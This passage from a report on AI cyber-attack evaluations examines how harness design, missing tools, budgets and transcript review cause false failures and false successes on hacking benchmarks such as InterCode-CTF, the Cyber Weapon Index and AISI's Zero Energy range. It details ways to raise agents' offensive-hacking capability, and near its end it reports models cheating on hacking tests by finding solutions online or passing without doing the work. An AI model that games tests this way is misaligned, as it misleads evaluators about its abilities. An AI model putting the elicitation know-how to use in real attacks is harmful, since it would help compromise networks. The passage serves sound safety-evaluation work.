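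Even Naptime limited some models' scores. When Glazunov and Brand doubled its step limit to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the original memory corruption tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76 at 20 attempts. Meta's buffer overflow prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a flaw, and they at first kept that omission. When they added one sentence explaining the task, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 at 20 attempts.

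These results show that Meta's test was too weak to support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still have been right at the time. Glazunov and Brand thought language models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. Each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, but in real work researchers spend much of their time working out where to look. Later that summer, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested the company's Llama 3 405B on the same kind of challenge. The model beat the others tested, but Meta judged that it still had no breakthrough ability to exploit flaws.

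### The rising scores on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF has 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the benchmark's first tests in 2023. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 (usually quoted as 29%). That September, Abramovich and colleagues reported solving 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, their harness with a live debugger. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2024) reported that a simpler agent with no interactive tools had solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

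EnIGMA's score covers all 100 tasks, but Turtayev and colleagues left out 15, including 12 that depended on internet resources that were no longer available and two that required the model to see an image. If EnIGMA failed all 15 of those, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, and Palisade's lead shrinks from 23 points to 10.

Palisade's agent also differed from the benchmark's original agent in almost every respect.

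| Feature | Original design | Palisade's final agent |
|---|---|---|
| History the model could see | Last five commands, with each output cut to 500 characters | All commands, with each output cut to 3,500 characters |
| Turns | 10 | 30, after an intermediate version with 12 |
| Format of commands | Extracted from the model's text | Structured output, which holds the model to a fixed format |
| Installed software | The benchmark's own container | Kali Linux, a system built for security testing, with 27 added programs and libraries |
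| Reasoning | None required | A written thought before each action, and a plan partway through |
| Models | One | GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plan |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 |

Some of these changes removed friction. Under the ten-turn limit, agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues chose most of the extra software based on what the model had tried to use. The other changes, such as having a second, better model write the plan, made a working agent stronger.

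Palisade's own tests help to separate the effects of extra attempts, a stronger model and a better harness. With the original design, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten, while GPT-4 went from 40 to 53. A stronger model also helped, since o1-preview solved 49 in one attempt. The harness's effect is clearest when the model stays the same. In a version of the final agent where GPT-4o did everything, including the planning, it solved 79 tasks in five attempts, 36 more than it had solved in ten with the original design.

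Turtayev and colleagues also changed one feature of the final agent at a time, a procedure called an ablation.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No added packages | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format instead of structured output | 73 |
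| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

No single change to the setup lowered the score by more than eight tasks, although the harness as a whole raised it by about 36. The features probably compensated for one another. An agent with 30 turns and five attempts has time to install a missing program or write a substitute, and a command that fails because of its format can succeed on the next try. In a test with ten turns and one attempt, losing the same program could lower the score much more. To find out whether a fault matters, evaluators therefore have to test it in the setup that produced the low score, because a more generous one may hide its effect. Differences of two or three tasks could also be due to chance.

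The 95% score has other weaknesses. Turtayev and colleagues improved the agent over several weeks on the same tasks they used to score it, a problem that METR's separate test set is meant to prevent. They also suspected that the models had seen some of the answers in training, because an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Even if the final agent had solved all nine, leaving them out would still give it 72 of 76, or 95%. But partial memories could have helped it with other tasks in ways this check would not detect.

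Turtayev and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had missed much of what the models could do. Their tests support this for GPT-4o. They did not test Gemini 1.0, so their results don't show how much of the gap between 29% and 95% came from ability that DeepMind's test missed and how much came from differences between the models.

### Docent and the missing packages

In March 2025, Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, ran the same benchmark with much smaller changes. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that uses language models to summarise, search and group transcripts, and demonstrated it on GPT-4o running in Inspect's default agent. The model attempted 79 InterCode-CTF tasks five times each and succeeded in 68.6% of runs.

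Meng and colleagues used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck and noticed that it kept calling programs that weren't installed. They then had Docent list those programs and added 14 packages. The packages included tools for reading image metadata, extracting hidden files, analysing network traffic and doing arithmetic on very large numbers. The success rate rose to 78%.

In a shorter post, Transluce attributes the whole gain to "simply adding those packages", but its full account also lists switching on network access. Network access mattered for at least one task, which required the agent to download a program. GPT-4o failed that task when the container was offline and solved it reliably when it was online. A single task that goes from never solved to always solved adds about 1.3 percentage points. Some of the new packages also need a connection, including one that looks up the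 owner of an internet address and one that queries an online database of factorised numbers. Missing packages therefore explain much of the rise, but Transluce's results don't show exactly how much.

This is still the cleanest measure of friction among the four cases. Meng and colleagues kept the model, agent, tasks and number of runs the same, gave no hints, and didn't score by the best of several attempts. With 395 runs in each setup, the gain was about 37 successes, which chance is unlikely to explain. Palisade's ablation of its added packages changed even less of the setup, but it started with an agent that solved nearly every task, and the difference was only three tasks.

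The choice of packages is another strength, because the model had already tried to call the missing programs, which showed that it could identify the tools it needed. *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a less clear case. An agent failed to find a flag in a disk image until it received a hint that a forensic toolkit would be useful. It then installed the toolkit and solved the task. The agent had gained information as well as a tool, so its earlier failure may have been partly due to a lack of skill.

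In the earlier formula, score = (1 − f) × p, a rise from 68.6% to 78% means that f was about 12% in the default setup. The true share was probably higher, because Meng and colleagues found four broken tasks that the new packages could not repair. One had a wrongly formatted answer, one had an outdated answer, and two required the model to see images, which the harness did not allow. GPT-4o failed all four in every run. Without them, it would have scored about 82% in the improved setup, and f would be about one sixth.

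GPT-4o had failed seven other tasks in all five of its runs. Meng and colleagues got it to solve five of them with small interventions, but most of these interventions did more than remove friction. For example, they suggested that the model consider other ways of encoding numbers, or told it to look at a file it had found and ignored. In one case, they had the agent use a tool that could read a damaged-looking disk image, but it still failed until they also hinted at where the flag might be. By METR's standard, several of the original failures would count as real, because a hint about one puzzle does not help with others.

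The gain from repairs was far smaller than in Project Naptime. Inspect's default agent could already reason, run commands and respond to errors, and repairing its environment added about nine points. Meta's original test allowed none of those things, and replacing it multiplied the score many times over. This suggests that a modest safety margin might cover the friction left in a competent setup, but that no reasonable margin would cover a setup that keeps the model from working in the normal way. The nine-point gain is weak evidence for the size of that margin, because it is a single result for GPT-4o on school-level puzzles.

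Evaluators still give agents test environments that lack needed tools, but they can catch the problem early with pilot runs. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a study in which agents wrote programs to solve logic problems, began with a deliberately minimal environment. Using Docent on pilot runs, the researchers found that the agents kept calling common command-line tools that weren't installed, including a debugger. They installed the tools before the full experiment, and also fixed memory crashes in the grader and file permissions that blocked access to the data.

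### The Cyber Weapon Index

The largest claim is also the most recent and the least supported. In September 2026, the American consulting company and defence contractor Booz Allen published the Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of 18 models. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), each model controlled a real attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, "without a tool menu or additional scaffolding". Booz Allen wanted to measure the model's own ability rather than that of the software around it.

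The index averages two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The other measures how far the model gets in an attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full administrative control, with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen judged progress from the network's logs instead of the model's account of its actions.

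Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80. It took control of the network in every attempt when it had a stolen login, and it was the only model to succeed without one. Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2 also reached full control, though less reliably, according to Booz Allen's table. Press accounts, however, often say that only Mythos did. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. It scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for the network attack, where it got no further than initial access.

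Booz Allen writes that, with an attack harness, "Claude Sonnet rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as the 15th-ranked model having "matched the leader", which goes further than the evidence. Booz Allen doesn't name the version of Sonnet, although Sonnet 5 is the only one in the table. It doesn't give a score or number of attempts for the run with the harness, and it describes the supporting software only as "relatively simple". It also doesn't say whether Sonnet came close to Mythos at finding flaws, where Sonnet had scored 0, or only at moving through the network.

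Even a published score would leave some questions open. Booz Allen compared Sonnet in a harness with Mythos working alone, so the result can't show that the two models are equally capable, since Mythos might have improved in the same harness too. If Sonnet had refused some of the attack steps when working alone, the harness may also have raised its score partly by making it more willing to help. Booz Allen notes that a model may decline an attack in one setting and carry it out when it has specialised tools or a different framing.

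The claim is still plausible, since older Anthropic models running in Claude Code completed every attack in RAND's tests. Models working alone in Booz Allen's test also used a minimal harness, so the low scores in the index are for models in that setup. Booz Allen acknowledges that it does not know what Chinese and open-weight models could do with harnesses built for them.

Booz Allen soon issued an updated edition with an addendum that revises the rankings, but it left the original report unchanged, including the claim about Sonnet. Sanabria (2026) reports in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that, in the revised results, GPT-6 Astra had joined Mythos in reliably taking over the network, and three other models did so occasionally. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had extended the index to 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, and was still testing them without supporting software.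 The index now marks models that refused to attack, such as Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in its finding that cheap software can turn an ordinary model into a leading attacker, because the finding makes one of its products look more necessary. On the day it released the report, it launched Guile, which misleads AI attackers about the network they are in (Booz Allen, 2026). In the report, Booz Allen recommends that organisations adopt this kind of protection and says that it reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in the company's own tests. The finding may still be true, but this interest is a reason to want the details that Booz Allen left out.

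Sanabria, who writes a newsletter for security professionals, found the index fairly straightforward and its choice of network realistic, but criticised it for omitting costs. He also found some charts confusing because they list more models as reaching the objective than the text says can complete the attack. He assumed that no one was actively defending the network. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and says it used intrusion-detection sensors to verify what the models did, but does not say whether anything tried to stop the attacks.

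### Which comparisons isolate the harness

The table ranks the comparisons by how precisely each one links a change in score to a change in the setup. For Naptime and Palisade, it uses the fairest pair of scores instead of the headline figures. The published InterCode-CTF series has its own row because it is much less informative than Palisade's internal tests.

| Rank | Comparison | Model | Scores | What limits the comparison |
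|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Docent on InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o in both | 68.6% to 78% of runs | Transluce added packages and network access together |
| 2 | Naptime on buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo in both | 0.02 to 0.71 on one attempt | Written reasoning, tools and extra steps all arrived at once |
| 3 | Palisade's tests on InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o in both | 43 to 79 of 85 tasks | Palisade replaced the whole harness, developed it on the scored tasks and cut attempts from ten to five |
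| 4 | Published InterCode-CTF series | Gemini 1.0, then GPT-4o with o1-preview | 29% to 95% | The model, the tasks and the number of attempts changed as well |
| 5 | Cyber Weapon Index | Claude Sonnet, version not stated | 13 for Sonnet 5 alone, no score with the harness | Booz Allen has not described the harness, and refusals may have played a part |

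## Whether stronger models still depend on the setup

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the models in most of those re-runs, date from a time when agents often lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from errors. Newer models seem to depend less on the setup for short tasks in well-built harnesses, but the evidence of this is much weaker for long tasks.

### Where the dependence has shrunk

Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that language models usually failed at hacking attacks that spread across many machines when they had to write every low-level command. The models did much better with a purpose-built toolkit that turned broad instructions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, into working commands. An evaluator without the toolkit would have badly underestimated them. Anthropic later reported that newer Claude models could carry out such attacks without it, using standard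 open-source tools. The toolkit might still make the newer models faster or more reliable.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 55 fields, and ran 14 models on its 152 public tasks in a single harness, OpenClaw. The best model solved 21.1% and the weakest 4.3%, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. When they kept the model fixed and changed the harness, the spread was 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that, among well-engineered systems, the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of harness.

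That ratio partly reflects how many models and harnesses the study compared, because a spread tends to grow with the number of items. For normally distributed scores, the expected spread is about 3.4 standard deviations for 14 items, 2.3 for five and 1.7 for three. Sun and colleagues used five harnesses for GPT-5.5 and three for Opus 4.7. Dividing each spread by the matching figure gives a standard deviation of about 4.9 points across models, 2.1 across harnesses for GPT-5.5 and 4.3 across harnesses for Opus 4.7. The harness may therefore have mattered almost as much as the model for Opus 4.7, though three harnesses are too few for a firm estimate.

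The same results show a much larger gap between harnesses for an older model, GPT-5.4. It solved 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw, almost the same as GPT-5.5, but only 7.2% in Codex, where GPT-5.5 solved 24.0%. An evaluator who used only Codex, the baseline OpenAI recommends for its own models, would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was more than three times as good as GPT-5.4.

Other findings by Sun and colleagues suggest that most of the remaining failures came from the models rather than the setup. Only 3.8% of runs hit the five-hour time limit. They attributed about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Their simplified version of OpenClaw also did about as well as the original with the same model. A strong model apparently doesn't need an elaborate harness for this kind of task, as long as the harness's basic parts work.

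Several studies find that weaker models benefit more from a better harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, elaborate harnesses beat a minimal one by 9.6 and 13.6 points with weaker models, and by less with stronger ones. The benchmark's maximum score may explain part of this difference, since a model that already solves 80% of the tasks can gain at most 20 points.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and measured how much each model's results varied between harnesses. When a score of 0.8 was enough to pass a task, models with higher average scores varied less (a rank correlation of −0.73). When only a perfect score counted, the relationship disappeared (+0.16). Strong models may get most of a task right in any harness, while the harness still affects whether they finish it. This matters in hacking tests, where an exploit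 that is 80% correct usually gets no credit.

*It's Not the Capability* (2026) found that sensitivity to the harness did not decline steadily as models became more capable. In 432 runs, a leading chat model did best with a light harness, a leading reasoning model did best with a strict one, and a model with only two billion parameters was about as stable in every harness as a much stronger open model. The study is small, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models are less sensitive.

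Some apparent harness effects may also be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three widely used coding harnesses across seven models. No harness led on average, and switching harnesses changed about as many task results as rerunning the same one. Larger differences appeared only with particular pairings of model and harness. For example, one harness did not continue a response that had been cut off. An average across models can hide such a fault, even if it ruins the results of the model under test.

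### Strong models that the wrong harness holds back

Stronger models may gain less from a good harness but still lose a lot from a bad one. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests reasoning over long inputs, with and without a harness. The best harness raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, from 0% to 38.5%, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 60% to 68%. A different harness, OpenCode, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average to 40.5%. On a task that required finding an unusual memo, the model scored 44% without a harness, 10% in OpenCode and 100% in a harness called mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who used only OpenCode would have greatly underestimated the model's ability on this task.

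*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested five recent models in four harnesses on three sets of computer tasks. It counted one run per task and reran tasks affected by infrastructure failures. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scores in the four harnesses.

| Model | General terminal tasks | Professional tasks | Hard command-line tasks |
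|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 10 | 6 |

The two strongest models' scores varied least across harnesses on the general terminal tasks, which fits the optimistic view. But Claude Opus 5, one of those two, had the scores that varied most on the hard command-line tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores varied little on those tasks because it solved almost none of them in any harness.

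The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 hard command-line tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a much leaner harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. The five-task difference in OpenHands could be chance, but the 19-task difference in PI is too large for that. Anyone who tested only in PI would have judged Claude Opus 5 half as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

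Li and colleagues read transcripts to find out why the pairings differ. In ten matched pairs of runs, the model itself began 180 of the 192 responses to an error. The difference usually depended on whether the harness had returned the error in a form the model could use. PI's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs there got stuck on a command that never returned, with no message alerting the model to the problem. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this by setting its own time limits. PI also ends a run when a response reaches the maximum length. Another harness, openJiuwen, prompts the model to continue, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed earned some credit.

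These are ordinary computer tasks, but hung commands and premature stops also spoil hacking runs. The size of the effect depends on which harnesses a study includes. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. That ratio is nearly one to one, compared with three to one in Agents' Last Exam.

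### Memory and budget on long tasks

Stronger models can work productively for longer, so some limits matter more than they used to. Stopping a test after two hours doesn't change the result for a weak agent that gets stuck after one, but it records a failure for an agent that would have succeeded on the second day.

When a run becomes too long for the context window, a harness can use compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary of what matters, such as passwords found, machines reached and approaches that failed. GPT-5.5's better results on OpenAI's cyber ranges came from a harness that used compaction.

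The setup also had a large effect on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on a set of puzzle games was surprisingly low, and that it tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that enabled compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score. Puzzle games are not attacks, but both require an agent to remember what it has already tried.

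The best evidence on hacking itself comes from tests of token budgets. AISI and Irregular each gave models from before and during November 2025 far larger budgets than usual, with compaction or a similar method so that the models could use them. Older models levelled off early, while newer ones kept improving. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the models, but the difference between older and newer models in the same type of harness suggests that the ability to use a long run depends partly on the model.

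AISI saw the same pattern on its cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs money but no technical skill to raise the budget, so even an evaluator modelling a novice has to decide how much that novice would spend.

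AISI reports that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings of the smaller one, so each doubling adds

25 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points

An evaluator with a 50% threshold would have put the model below it at both tested budgets. If the trend continued, however, the model would reach 50% at about 660 million tokens, about 13 times the larger budget. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At 13 times those figures, an attempt would cost between about $130 and $800, which a criminal group could easily pay.

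The extrapolation may fail, since a success rate can't exceed 100% and some runs fail for reasons that extra tokens can't fix. The trend may also be specific to hacking, since a larger budget barely helped Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's software tasks.

Harnesses and models also tend to improve at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. AISI reports that the success rate on Irregular's hardest private challenges rose from near zero to roughly 60%. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes the improvement to leading models "augmented with improved agentic scaffolding", so it is unclear how much the old harness had led testers to underestimate earlier models.

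### Zero Energy

AISI compared recent models on a long attack in its newest cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not plant a weak route for models to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

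| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals probably don't explain the failures. The models had no internet access. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, and AISI excluded that run rather than counting it as a failure.

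The successes show that a strong model can make up for missing tools but still depends on having enough time. Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools, which Constantin reports AISI had not seen in its ranges before. In a sealed sandbox, a missing program would have stopped many earlier agents, but a model that can write a substitute is much less affected. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or more, so a one-day limit would have turned most of its perfect record into failures.

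The meaning of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures is less clear. The Astra results show that a model can reach the goal, that the necessary targets run and that the scoring registers a success. A dead server or missing file that blocked every route would have stopped the Astra models too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a misconfiguration by AISI gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with this extra access.

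These points rule out many faults in the range, but not the possibility that a limit or the harness suited GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score tripled with two settings, and its average on long inputs ranged from 40.5% to 68% depending on the harness. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If it works more slowly than Astra, which needed almost two days, a time limit could explain at least some of the failures.

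Short tasks barely show large differences in skill. In Irregular's tests of single steps in a network attack, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. At 94% per step, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete about 29% of 20-step attacks (0.94²⁰), rather than none. But the steps in Zero Energy are probably harder than Irregular's, because nobody planted them. AISI says the Astra models did original research, forming hypotheses about the network and testing them. GPT-5.6 Sol may lack that skill, and short, well-defined challenges would not reveal this.

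With the setup and limits AISI used, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly worse at Zero Energy than either Astra model, but its failures don't show that it cannot solve the range. AISI could learn more by testing whether GPT-5.6 Sol gets further with a much larger budget or in a second harness.

The uncertainty has a limited effect on the decision about safeguards, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already treated the model as High in cybersecurity. Its failures on Zero Energy bear only on whether it reaches Critical. One criterion for Critical is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. AISI regards the Astra results as support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

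### Which low scores remain doubtful

The leading developers' newest models pass so many hacking tests that a false failure rarely changes whether they reach the High threshold. Harness friction can still change the finding for smaller models, models from newer developers, and thresholds above High.

Small models gain most from a good harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored zero on the long-input tests without a harness, but with its best one it came within two points of GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenCode. Booz Allen claims that a cheap harness brought a Claude Sonnet model close to the top of its Cyber Weapon Index, which would be another example if true. Developers may test their smaller models less thoroughly because they expect them to be safe, and a weak setup would then confirm that expectation.

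The common harnesses may not suit models from newer developers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, often writes malformed tool calls. OpenHands ends a run after an agent repeats the same failing action several times, and Li and colleagues found that this rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the required text. In one of these runs, the model had finished its design but written no code when the rule stopped it. The same design passed in two other harnesses. On the hard command-line tasks, Kimi K3 solved 11% in OpenHands and 29% in openJiuwen, which was its best harness on all three benchmarks.

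It is unknown whether a fault like this has affected Kimi K3's hacking scores. The news site TechInformed reports that in the joint test by AISI and CAISI, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average with up to 100 million tokens, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Most of that gap could easily be real. But evaluators know less about how to get the best performance from a model when its developer doesn't help them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex.

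Such a mistake is also harder to undo when the model's weights are public. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. With a gap this small, a harness that understates a model's capability by a few months of progress could make the model look a full generation behind.

At the highest thresholds, the tasks are long and difficult, and even the best models fail many of them. Evaluators need days of running time, careful handling of memory and more than one harness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports, for each group of challenges on real systems, the success rate of whichever harness did best. This keeps one unsuitable harness from lowering the reported rate, but if every harness stops after a few hours, none will show that a model can complete an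 attack that takes two days.

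## What transcripts reveal about false failures and false successes

Running a model in a second harness can show that the setup affects its score, but evaluators have to read transcripts to find out why. Transcripts can reveal false failures, where the model failed for some reason other than a lack of skill, and false successes, where it got the answer without using the skill under test. Kirgis and colleagues list both among the threats to an evaluation's credibility. Correcting only one of them can make the score less accurate than the raw score was.

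### AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

In 2025, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its private capture-the-flag tests. Nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. Two developers released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI anonymised them as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, oldest first.

Each model worked in a simple loop with five tools: a command-line shell, a Python interpreter, a disassembler and a decompiler for examining compiled programs, and a tool for submitting flags. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The model could submit any number of flags. If it wrote a message without calling a tool, the harness prompted it to continue.

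Nothing looked wrong in the scores. Newer models did better, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. AISI first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, looking for signs of bugs or under-elicitation. Some models refused to hack, some gave up, and some repeated themselves or became incoherent. AISI could not tell from a sample how common these behaviours were.

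AISI therefore computed summary statistics for all the transcripts, such as their length and how often each model called each tool. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of model B4's had roughly 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically sent these refusals through the flag-submission tool, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or 85 times per attempt. A transcript with only one message from the model would have suggested a false success, due to a lucky guess or a broken scoring program, but AISI found no such transcripts.

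Keyword searches then found a standard refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. They also found that 31% of B5's transcripts contained a warning that the request might violate the developer's usage policy.

AISI also had another language model, GPT-4.1, scan transcripts for statements that models could word in many ways, such as that the task was impossible with the information provided. GPT-4.1 read one message at a time because this was more reliable than reading a whole transcript at once. Scanning ten failed transcripts from each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement. In 20% to 60% of their messages, B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

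The scans found almost no refusals by B5, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the keyword searches. The searches counted every transcript in which the phrase appeared at least once, while the scans measured the share of messages that contained it, and only in a small sample. A run of 400 messages with one refusal therefore counts fully in the searches but hardly affects the scans' result. The 10% figure doesn't mean that B5 abandoned a tenth of its attempts.

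### Which problems came from the harness

Few of the problems AISI found were clearly harness faults.

| Finding | Models affected | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, often sent as flag submissions | B4, in about 30% of attempts | Model behaviour |
| Usage-policy warnings | B5, in 31% of transcripts | The developer's safeguards |
| Giving up after an initial attempt | A1, B2 and B3 | Model behaviour, which better prompts might change |
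| Tool calls in under 75% of messages | B1, B2 and B3 | Unclear |
| Very little reasoning, although AISI had set it to high | A3 and A4 | Unclear |
| Errors in parsing tool calls | A negligible number overall | The harness, had there been many |

The harness worsened the effect of B4's refusals by letting the model submit them until its budget ran out, but capping submissions would not have made the model attempt the task.

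The low rate of tool calls could have come from the models or from AISI's instructions. AISI thinks different prompts might have raised it. Every message without a tool call also triggered another prompt to continue, which used tokens and filled the context window. This rule was reasonable, but combined with the models' tendency to send messages without tool calls, it could have hurt performance more than either would alone.

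The lack of reasoning by A3 and A4 is just as hard to interpret. AISI allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, and B4 and B5 used about as many tokens for reasoning as for the rest of their output. A3 and A4 may have used little reasoning because the tasks seemed to require little, or the setting may not have worked as AISI intended for that developer's models.

Even a direct complaint from a model can be ambiguous. A1 ended one run by blaming its failure on a lack of access to the program it was supposed to analyse. If AISI had forgotten to supply the file, that would be a harness fault. But some capture-the-flag tasks require the model to attack a remote service without access to its files, in which case A1 would have misunderstood the task. An evaluator has to compare the sandbox with the task's intended solution to tell which happened.

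The negligible number of parsing errors rules out one common way of mishandling a model's commands, but it does not rule out limits that produce no error. For example, AISI's harness showed each model its earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning. This omission would not appear as a fault in a transcript, because the harness was working as designed. OpenAI later tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games with two settings, one of which retained the model's earlier reasoning.

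### Why finding a fault is not enough

AISI could not tell whether the models would have solved more tasks without the refusals and missing tool calls, though it thought B4 might have scored much higher. If B4 had been as good at the tasks it refused as at the others, its success rate per attempt would have been about 1.4 times as high (1 ÷ 0.70), so a rate of 35%, for example, would have become 50%. If it mostly refused the hardest tasks, the increase would have been smaller.

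Only fixing the test setup and re-running the task can show whether the setup caused a failure. Transluce did this when it installed the programs that GPT-4o kept trying to call, and the model's success rate rose. A re-run also tests whether a failure that METR would call spurious was easy to fix.

Sometimes a model is weak even though the runs that suggest it are obviously faulty. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) discarded a set of 23 runs by Grok 4.20 because the model had barely acted. Eighteen runs ended within six messages, and 13 contained no tool calls. Counting them as failures would not have measured the model's skill. Grok 4.20 did attempt the tasks with two other prompts, but it solved only two of the 23 without cheating with one prompt and one with the other, so it probably was weak at them.

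Automated review can also miss problems. AISI's scanner read what the models wrote but not what the tools returned, so it could detect an error message about a missing program only if the model mentioned it. More than three quarters of B5's messages contained no commentary. AISI spot-checked the scanner's answers but did not measure how often it was wrong.

Dreadnode's reviewers found that a language model judged short transcripts well but overlooked evidence in those with more than 100 messages, such as a search for the flag file at step 200. The average transcript in their study had about 111 messages, and most of AISI's had more than 100. The reviewers therefore added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, had the language model reconsider cases where its results differed from the program's, and had a person resolve any remaining differences.

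### How often models cheat on hacking tests

The same methods can find false successes. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it. A model might find the solution online, or get a passing score without doing the work. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, explains that a model can cheat in this sense without breaking an explicit rule.

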